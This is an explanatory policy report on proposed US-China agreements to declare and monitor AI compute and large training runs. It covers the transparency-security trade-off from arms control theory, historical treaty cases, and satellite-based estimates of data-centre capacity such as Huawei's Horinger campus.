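# What a rival learns from monitoring national AI compute and frontier training runs

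## What an AI monitoring agreement would record

Under an artificial intelligence (AI) monitoring agreement, governments would tell one another how much AI computing capacity they have and what they use it for. The United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, have no such agreement. Researchers have proposed several, some to limit how far anyone develops AI and others only to keep governments from being surprised. The proposals focus on hardware because developers build the most capable AI systems in large data centres with many specialised chips, and an outsider can count buildings and chips more easily than ideas or software.

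A government that learns from the same data how many chips a rival owns, and when the rival's companies are training new systems, can also try to work out how strong the rival will become, how soon, and what it is planning. How much a government could learn this way affects whether either side would sign an agreement.

### Compute and training

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Researchers call the capacity of these chips compute, and a country's compute stock is all the AI chips it holds at a given date. Because chips differ greatly in speed,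 analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of one H100, introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022.

Researchers give the size of a training run as the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. The sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ in 90 days.

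*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The cluster just described could complete either run in about two weeks or less. Companies often don't disclose these figures, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates exist for only some models.

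Training compute is a rough measure of how advanced a model is. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute, but better algorithms and data also raise capability. They do so quickly enough that, as Scher and colleagues point out, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a few years from now could be much more capable than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Training compute is therefore a better guide when comparing models of about the same date than models several years apart.

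### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, describes a simple agreement that can serve as a test case. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. Both could still train models as large as they liked. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but a useful one, because it makes surprise less harmful while letting both sides carry on.

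Companies would do most of the work. National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something looked wrong, it could request managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenges, because a warning would come too late if the secretariat discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model.

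The agreement depends on Daley's explicit assumption that both governments want warning more than concealment. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to join. Limiting the agreement to two countries is also a simplification, since other states host chips and rent them out. A list of chips on Chinese soil would miss the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in those data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

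Daley names no figure for the threshold, which would largely determine how much a rival learns. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement is much stricter, would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the upper figure in about three days and the lower one in about 42 minutes. Thresholds that low would require laboratories to declare ordinary research, and a rival would see much of their routine work. A threshold close to the largest runs yet attempted would produce only a few declarations a year.

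Training compute can serve as the trigger because a large run needs chips, electricity and coordination, so Daley argues that it can leave evidence before the model is complete. He does not expect this to remain true. Some models now gain new abilities by computing for longer at inference, with no new training run to declare.

### What the parties would declare

Daley mentions what a monitor might ask for when checking a run: chip inventories, how the chips are connected, utilisation, network traffic and the training workload. He does not draft a declaration form. The last three items would expose a laboratory's methods directly, so a first agreement would probably try to do without them. The table sets out a simpler minimum, based on what the secretariat would need to check the arithmetic.

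| Field | What a party would report | What the secretariat needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and types | Number of chips of each model | To calculate how much compute the party could use in a given period |
| Sites | Location and operator of each data centre | To check the inventory by visit or satellite |
| Power capacity | Megawatts available at each site | To test whether the chip count is plausible |
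| Size of each run | Planned FLOP, then actual FLOP | To decide whether the run is above the threshold |
| Start and duration | Planned dates, then actual dates | To give warning, and to match the run to particular chips |
| Changes over time | Regular updates of every field above | To account for deliveries, retirements and transfers |

Chip types matter as much as counts. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. He said Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to build its own chips. A Chinese inventory would therefore mix American and domestic chips of very different speeds, so the total number of chips would be a poor measure of computing power.

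A site's power capacity provides another check on its declared chip count. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or around twice that with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. If a party declared 10,000 H100s at a site with 50 megawatts of AI capacity, the secretariat would have reason to ask what the other 36 megawatts or so were for.

It is harder to show that nobody has carried out a run in secret. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips declares one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 58 days at 40% utilisation. In the other 32 days of a 90-day quarter, the cluster could have performed another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The owner may have used that time for inference or small experiments, left the chips idle, or trained a second model. To rule out a second model, the secretariat needs some evidence about those 32 days too, so an agreement nominally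 about a few large runs tends to spread to everything the chips do.

The fields also overlap, so leaving one out conceals less than a negotiator might hope. If the same declaration omitted the chip inventory but still reported 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 58 days, a rival could divide the compute by the time and estimate that the developer used about 10,000 H100e at 40% utilisation, or about 13,000 at 30%.

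### Ownership, use and the means of checking

The first three fields in the table belong to an ownership declaration, which lists the AI chips and data centres a party has and where they are. Run sizes and dates belong to a use declaration, which states what the party did with those chips and data centres. Updates apply to both declarations.

The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), shows that use declarations and ownership declarations serve different purposes. A verifier must first establish that declared uses of compute follow the rules, which requires use declarations. It must then establish that there are no undeclared uses, which requires an account of all activity at known data centres and some assurance that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Without an ownership declaration,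 the verifier has no total against which to check the declared uses.

Proposals differ on how detailed the inventory must be. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Scher and colleagues would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, which is about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit leaves a wide margin against secret training. Enforcing the 16-H100e limit would also give the other side something close to a full national inventory, whereas under the looser rule it would see only the major sites.

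Declarations need checking, and a rival can do some of this without the other side's help. Unilateral monitoring relies on satellites, espionage or public records, while cooperative monitoring covers whatever the monitored side permits, such as declarations, inspections or sensors. Baker and colleagues examine six methods of verification and describe only national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images and open sources, as possibly feasible unilaterally. The other five are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

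Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially, though the methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on declarations, people and intelligence agencies, and much less on devices that could confirm compliance while keeping the details private.

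### What else a rival could infer

In Daley's test case, the compliance question is only whether either country has carried out a run above the threshold without declaring it. Collateral information is anything else that monitoring reveals, and nearly every field in the table contains some. Political scientists have argued that revealing it can be enough to prevent an agreement.

A rival could use the declarations to draw three main inferences:

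- **From totals to capability.** Knowing the compute stock, the rival estimates the most that the other country's AI could do.
- **From run schedules to timing and priorities.** Knowing when large runs start and how long they last, the rival estimates when new models will arrive and which projects matter most. Daley expects analysts to attempt this even with narrow compliance data.
- **From growth to intentions.** Seeing chips and power capacity increase faster than before, the rival concludes that the other government has decided to race, or is preparing for a conflict.

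None of these conclusions follows automatically. Two countries with equal chip stocks may have algorithms of very different quality, and a company may buy chips only because it has more customers. Some of the information is also already known. The drawback of signing is the marginal information, meaning whatever a declaration adds to what the rival already knew or could estimate through unilateral monitoring.

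### Where US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but on subjects other than monitoring. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent also proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of that proposal.

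The two governments reached an agreement within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for incidents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither passage mentions chip inventories, data centres or training runs, so neither commitment includes compute declarations.

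The plans for the next round, due in November, did not include a declaration either. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (on what the November dialogue would discuss), from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, listed common standards for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a broader international framework for AI governance. The reporting rules are closest to a declaration, because the two sides would have to agree on which events to report, how quickly, and with what information. But they would cover models that had already gone out of control, whereas Daley's agreement would require notice before training began. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

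Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The result on weapons was firmer. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, a

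commitment that does not require counting chips.

Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed on 24 November that the US-China AI dialogue next take up developers' duties before they release a system. Its caption still gave November as the date of the next round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

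## When disclosed information makes an agreement unsafe

Governments could save large sums by agreeing to limit weapons, but they rarely do. The familiar explanation is that they fear secret cheating. A government that meant to comply could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect anywhere, but governments almost never do this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns something about how to attack it.

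Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, no agreement can hold once the harm from disclosing collateral information passes a certain limit. Daley and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to superintelligence, both apply the trade-off to AI.

### The two requirements

The model has two states. B could arm, and A wants to know whether B is arming. In every period they divide something worth 1, such as disputed territory or influence. Both care less about later periods: δ, a number below 1, is the weight they put on the next period relative to the present one, so the whole stream of periods is worth 1/(1 − δ). Each period runs as follows:

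1. A either begins a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also brings conflict.
3. If B accepts, B may invest in arms at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ. Everyone can see a success, and it makes B stronger from then on.
4. If the investment fails, A may still detect it before the next period. The detection probability, τ, is lower when B is closed, because A then has only its own intelligence, and higher when B is open. A can miss an investment but never gets a false alarm.

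"Conflict" covers any costly response by A, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, an arms race and an all-out race to build more powerful AI. A's value from conflict is W_A(closed) when B is closed and W_A(open) when B is open. W_A(open) is at least as large as W_A(closed), and the difference measures how much the disclosed information would help A fight or race.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. A already expects B to arm, so B's secrecy does not hide that. As Coe and Vaynman point out in the article's appendix, B stays closed only to stop A from exploiting what it would see. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A offers B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

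A deal has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to detect secret arming that B would rather keep its larger share than risk losing it. The probability of detection must be higher if B could arm quickly or would gain a great deal by arming, but it never has to reach 100%. B only has to disclose information if A's own intelligence isn't good enough to meet this requirement. The security requirement then applies, so what A learns must not make conflict more attractive to A than the deal.

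Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring reveals only whether B is complying, some deal is always possible, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, so signing leaves A no worse off. Daley argues that a country expecting a decisive lead would stay out. Coe and Vaynman reach a different result because in their model A can compensate B with a larger share of whatever is in dispute. Rivals probably could not divide the benefits of advanced AI so easily.

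The appendix extends the model to two states, each able to build arms and monitor the other, which is closer to the situation between the United States and China. These states can make a deal based on mutual inspection only if the trade-off is mild for both, meaning that opening up would not be too dangerous for either one.

The danger of disclosure depends on what inspectors must see and which other secrets are in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow. Assembly is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases and would see much else there. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, develop this idea by rating 24 weapon technologies on how easily an observer can tell military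 from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Almost no agreements emerged for technologies that were widely used and whose military versions looked civilian, such as drones and cyber weapons. Whether AI computing is as hard to monitor safely is disputed.

### How much disclosure a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman express the security requirement as an inequality:

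1 + δ·W_A(open) − k + δ[λ·W_B(armed) + (1 − λ)·V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_B(armed) is B's value from conflict once its arming has succeeded, and V_B is what B would get with no deal. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide. On the left, the 1 is the current period, which they have already divided. The term with W_A(open) is what A would get by starting a conflict in the next period, while B is still open. The remaining terms are what B would get by leaving the deal openly, which means shutting out the monitors and then investing in arms. If the left-hand side is larger than the right, no division can keep both states in the deal.

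The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let δ = 0.9, so the total is 10. Let k = 0.1, λ = 0.1, W_B(armed) = 6 and V_B = 4. Leaving the deal is then worth this much to B:

−0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4) = 3.68

The condition becomes 1 + 0.9 × W_A(open) + 3.68 ≤ 10, so A's value from conflict can rise to about 5.91. If it was 4.5 when B was closed, disclosures can raise it by at most 1.41, or just under a third, without making the agreement unsafe.

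Part of the increase in conflict's value to A would not change A's behaviour. Without a deal, A could start a conflict worth 4.5 or tolerate B's arming. If A tolerated it, B would spend about 0.53 in total on investments before one succeeded, leaving 9.47 to divide. B would get 4 of that and A would get 5.47, so conflict becomes A's best alternative only if disclosure raises its value above 5.47.

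| A's value from conflict when B is open | Effect on the deal |
|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5.47 | A's best alternative to the deal is still to tolerate B's arming |
| 5.47 to 5.91 | Conflict becomes A's best alternative, so A can demand better terms, but a deal may survive |
| Above 5.91 | No division satisfies both states |

With the same numbers, A needs only about an 8% chance of detecting an investment in each period for a deal to work, as long as disclosure keeps A's value from conflict below 5.47. This is enough because B expects to gain only 0.08 from one secret investment, while a deal creates 0.53 of extra value. A can use that value to reward B, and can withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. Other numbers would give a much higher minimum, but the example shows why a deal can work without a party revealing everything.

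In the model, A's advantage disappears as soon as B shuts out the monitors. This fits declarations poorly, because a government that has handed over a list of its data centres cannot take it back, although the list becomes less accurate as operators install and retire chips.

### Two tests for a disclosure

The model represents everything A learns by a single number. A real declaration has many fields, and negotiators must decide which to accept. Two tests for this follow from how disclosure enters Coe and Vaynman's inequality, though they do not offer a procedure themselves.

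Negotiators can ask whether each field is marginal information, meaning something the rival doesn't already know. If A already knows a fact, A's plans for a conflict take account of it and W_A(closed) includes any advantage it brings, so declaring the fact adds nothing. For example, the location of a factory that a rival has photographed from space every week for years is not marginal information, even if the government classifies it.

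Negotiators can also ask whether the information would change A's best action. In the model, new information is harmless if A would act the same way whatever it turned out to be. In the example, a disclosure that raised A's value from conflict from 4.5 to 5.2 would give A new and useful information, but A would still not start a conflict. Outside the model, wars can also begin for unrelated reasons, so negotiators should consider what A would do in a conflict already under way, when knowing a better target could matter a great deal.

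A widely reported fact can pass both tests if verification turns a guess into certainty. Suppose newspapers often report that B's ammunition stores are empty, and A thinks there is a 50% chance they are right. On the example's scale, conflict is worth 7 to A if the stores are empty and 2 if they are full. The average is 4.5, so A leaves B alone. Inspectors then confirm that the stores are empty, which raises the value of conflict to 7, well above the 5.91 that a deal could offer A if the other values stay the same. If A had been nearly certain from the start, the inspectors' report would have changed little.

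The CIA weighed marginal information in much this way in 1951, when its *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* considered a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and inspect each other's forces. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so the CIA judged that the United States would probably gain more from the early stages if they were carefully designed. Later stages would cover more sensitive matters, and the Soviet Union could gain more from those. The CIA recommended that inspectors check numbers, types and sizes but stay away from technical specifications, manufacturing methods and new weapons, where the United States was ahead. It doubted that anyone could maintain this division in practice.

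A rival may learn nothing useful from a data field when an agreement is signed, but learn more from it five years later. Daley warns that a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better AI, or combine it with satellite images, hiring records and publications.

### Agreements on what rivals could already see

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and spies and newspapers reported on them. In 1932 the British Admiralty advised that inspectors did not need to check the number of ships or the size of their guns, because nobody could really doubt those facts. Spies could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought any large excess would be discovered. Rivals therefore learned almost nothing new from a declaration of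 battleships.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and countries with conscription could quickly recall trained men. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both the British and the French thought the system had worked. But neither Britain nor the United States wanted inspectors on its own territory. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

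Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, but find little support for this in the records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced agreements in 1972, followed a similar pattern. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about US warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past missile defences. By the time of SALT I, the United States was willing to rely on satellites, which could reliably count missile silos and submarines but not missiles. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines.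 The Soviet Union revealed little by accepting limits on things the United States had already counted.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes mainly to satellites. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so what changed after 1964 must have been their coverage and how far officials trusted the results. A footnote in the appendix mentions a competing explanation, that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it behind. The comparison shows convincingly why the negotiators chose to limit silos, but it is weaker evidence that satellites alone made an agreement possible.

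### Secrets that mattered and secrets that did not

Britain's shortage of war material during the 1932–33 disarmament conference in Geneva is the clearest case of a fact that passed both tests. The Admiralty warned that some stocks had fallen dangerously low and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and British ministers feared that if inspectors saw the storehouses, France would conclude that the promise was worthless.

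Foreign governments could read Britain's published defence budgets and might well have guessed that stocks were low, but inspection would have shown them the actual quantities. The weakness was also likely to last. 大久保's *イギリスとジュネーヴ軍縮会議（1932-1934 年）*, a summary of research on Britain and the Geneva conference, reports that in March 1932 the cabinet decided to stop planning on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, but not to rearm immediately.

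Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspection defeated the attempts at general disarmament. 大久保 puts more weight on Germany's demand for equality in arms. From the start, the conference had little chance of success unless the other powers let Germany rearm, and Germany walked out in October 1933. The British papers are good evidence that officials feared disclosure, but they do not show that the conference would have succeeded without that fear. The officials also worried most about the reaction of a friendly government, so the case only loosely fits a model of two rivals.

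Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91 is a more extreme case. To confirm that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it had weapons to hide, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating when the site contains something else worth protecting.

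The Iraqi case also weakens one possible solution, giving access to an independent body that reports only whether a state is complying. The inspectors in Iraq worked for a United Nations commission, which the CIA reportedly used to gather intelligence. A government asked to report its chip use to a joint secretariat, as in Daley's proposal, would have reason to worry about the same thing.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce what inspectors learn. It banned a class of missiles carried on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid satellite detection. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth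 technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA suggested giving up inspections altogether.

In the second round the two sides settled on several narrower kinds of inspection, including permanent monitoring at the exits of one production site in each country. The Soviet site made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the closed container, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning how the permitted one worked. Daley wants AI monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets in the same way, and calls this property "filterability". Even a narrow measurement can cause disputes, as when Soviet officials later complained that the device had recorded images several centimetres larger than the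 treaty allowed.

At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that military secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the generals but barely affect the balance of power. The state of the divisions would have been new to the Americans, but by the leaders' reckoning it failed the second test, because the United States would not have acted differently after learning it.

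### Objections

Some critics think that opposing aims are a bigger problem than monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia do not want the stability that the United States hopes to preserve. The model already includes opposing aims, since A and B each want as large a share as possible. Coe and Vaynman reply that two enemies can still gain by avoiding the cost of arming, and that sufficient monitoring would deter cheating even by a state that wants to overturn the existing order. This reply assumes that each government cares about the cost and that the other can offer it something acceptable in return.

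Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that governments have used agreements to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman answer that a government seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so the desire for superiority cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare.

Domestic politics is a more serious difficulty for the theory. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that negotiations failed partly because opponents of an agreement used disputes over verification to block one. These disputes could be very political, as in the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and Daley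 notes that neither came from a technical expert.

Coe and Vaynman respond that domestic disputes over verification matter only because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. If inspections revealed only that, a government could satisfy its most suspicious politicians by accepting as many inspections as they asked for. This argument is convincing when the politicians sincerely want more assurance, but it does not answer Gallagher's point about opponents who would reject any agreement, since those opponents can always raise another doubt. Daley expects people to do this with compute thresholds by citing every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

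Political change can also alter how dangerous inspections seem. Allan Krass, in a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), thought that changes elsewhere in politics were far more likely to affect attitudes to verification than the other way round. Egel and Vaynman (2021) observe in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union had once feared that openness to Western audiences would make its own citizens doubt the system. That fear had eased by the mid-1980s. New leaders with a different view of what they needed to hide helped make the INF inspections acceptable, as did the X-ray device.

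Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals are more likely to sign when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other's intentions. A government that was once certain its rival would cheat may now decide that cooperation is worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. In 1987, for example, American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Vaynman notes that Gorbachev's advisers had been studying President Reagan's falling popularity.

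## What outsiders already know about national compute

How much a rival learns from a declaration depends on what it could have worked out without one. The public record already allows fairly good estimates of the AI compute in large individual data centres in both the United States and China. Estimates of national totals are much rougher, especially for China. Governments presumably know more than the public, so the public record is a minimum for what a rival knows.

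Most of the site estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps an open database of AI data centres. In November 2025 the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, which had about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

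### How analysts estimate a site

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large AI data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts use those photographs to estimate the number of chips.

The analysts begin with a lead, such as a news report or a planning document, and search satellite images for the building. Rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation help them distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

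They then count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = heat each cooling unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server and network overhead)

compute in H100e = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

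IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The server and network overhead accounts for everything in the computer room besides the AI chips. This other equipment typically raises the power needed per chip by about three-quarters.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The flow of water through the towers, given in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure. Few checks agree this closely. Where the analysts had another figure to compare, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, but they had partly tuned the model to those figures. The real cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how an operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI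 expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Permits provide separate evidence in the United States. Operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and local governments often post the applications online. The size of the generators suggests how much power the site will use, although some of the largest sites now have far too little backup power to run at full load. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned, which can show outsiders what a company intends to build before construction starts. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of each building's power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

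The weakest step is inferring chips from power. Unless a company has disclosed what it installed, Epoch AI assumes that a site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they do not show the type or number of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* responds that images still allow independent checks on construction and broad estimates of capacity. It found that company announcements did not always match what was visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. Epoch AI's results support this response for power, but Heim and Pilz's point about chips still stands.

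Epoch AI also acknowledges several blind spots. Analysts may never hear of an obscure site, and sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a great deal of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when analysts know a site's capacity, they often don't know which company is renting it. Epoch AI's coverage estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest of the world's compute is not necessarily secret, since the database gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

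### Horinger, a large site in a closed country

Chinese data centres are a harder test of these methods because far fewer permits are available. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) condenses a report that Epoch AI published on 6 November about a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone carry little cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so the analysts concluded that those buildings probably did not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

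The analysts then worked out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such signs to estimate when buildings opened. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had a crane over it and no visible vapour. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so outsiders know when it opened to within about ten weeks. Building 2 showed no signs of operation, so the analysts relied on a local government announcement of a completion filing in September. They added three months for Huawei to install the servers and estimated that the building would open in late December.

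To estimate the compute, the analysts assumed that servers filled 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development zone. That left about 170 megawatts in the three buildings already running. They also assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated that the buildings held 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

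Much of this range comes from uncertainty about what is inside the buildings. If the racks were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e. If the same 170 megawatts supplied Nvidia B200s, which do more computing per watt, the site would hold more than 200,000 H100e. Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's chips, but other Chinese operators might well use them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e. The analysts believe the chips are Huawei's 910C and say only that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, "possibly" owns and uses them.

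If China declared the Horinger site, the United States would learn nothing new about its location and little about when its buildings opened. It would learn much more about how many chips the site held, because an exact number would replace an estimated range whose upper end is four times its lower end. A declaration of use could also reveal what the chips were used for, which images don't show.

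Journalists and companies sometimes supply such details earlier. TechNode (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Company claims can be much vaguer. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision Group has completed what it calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility, a description that doesn't include the number of chips.

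### Counting a whole country's chips

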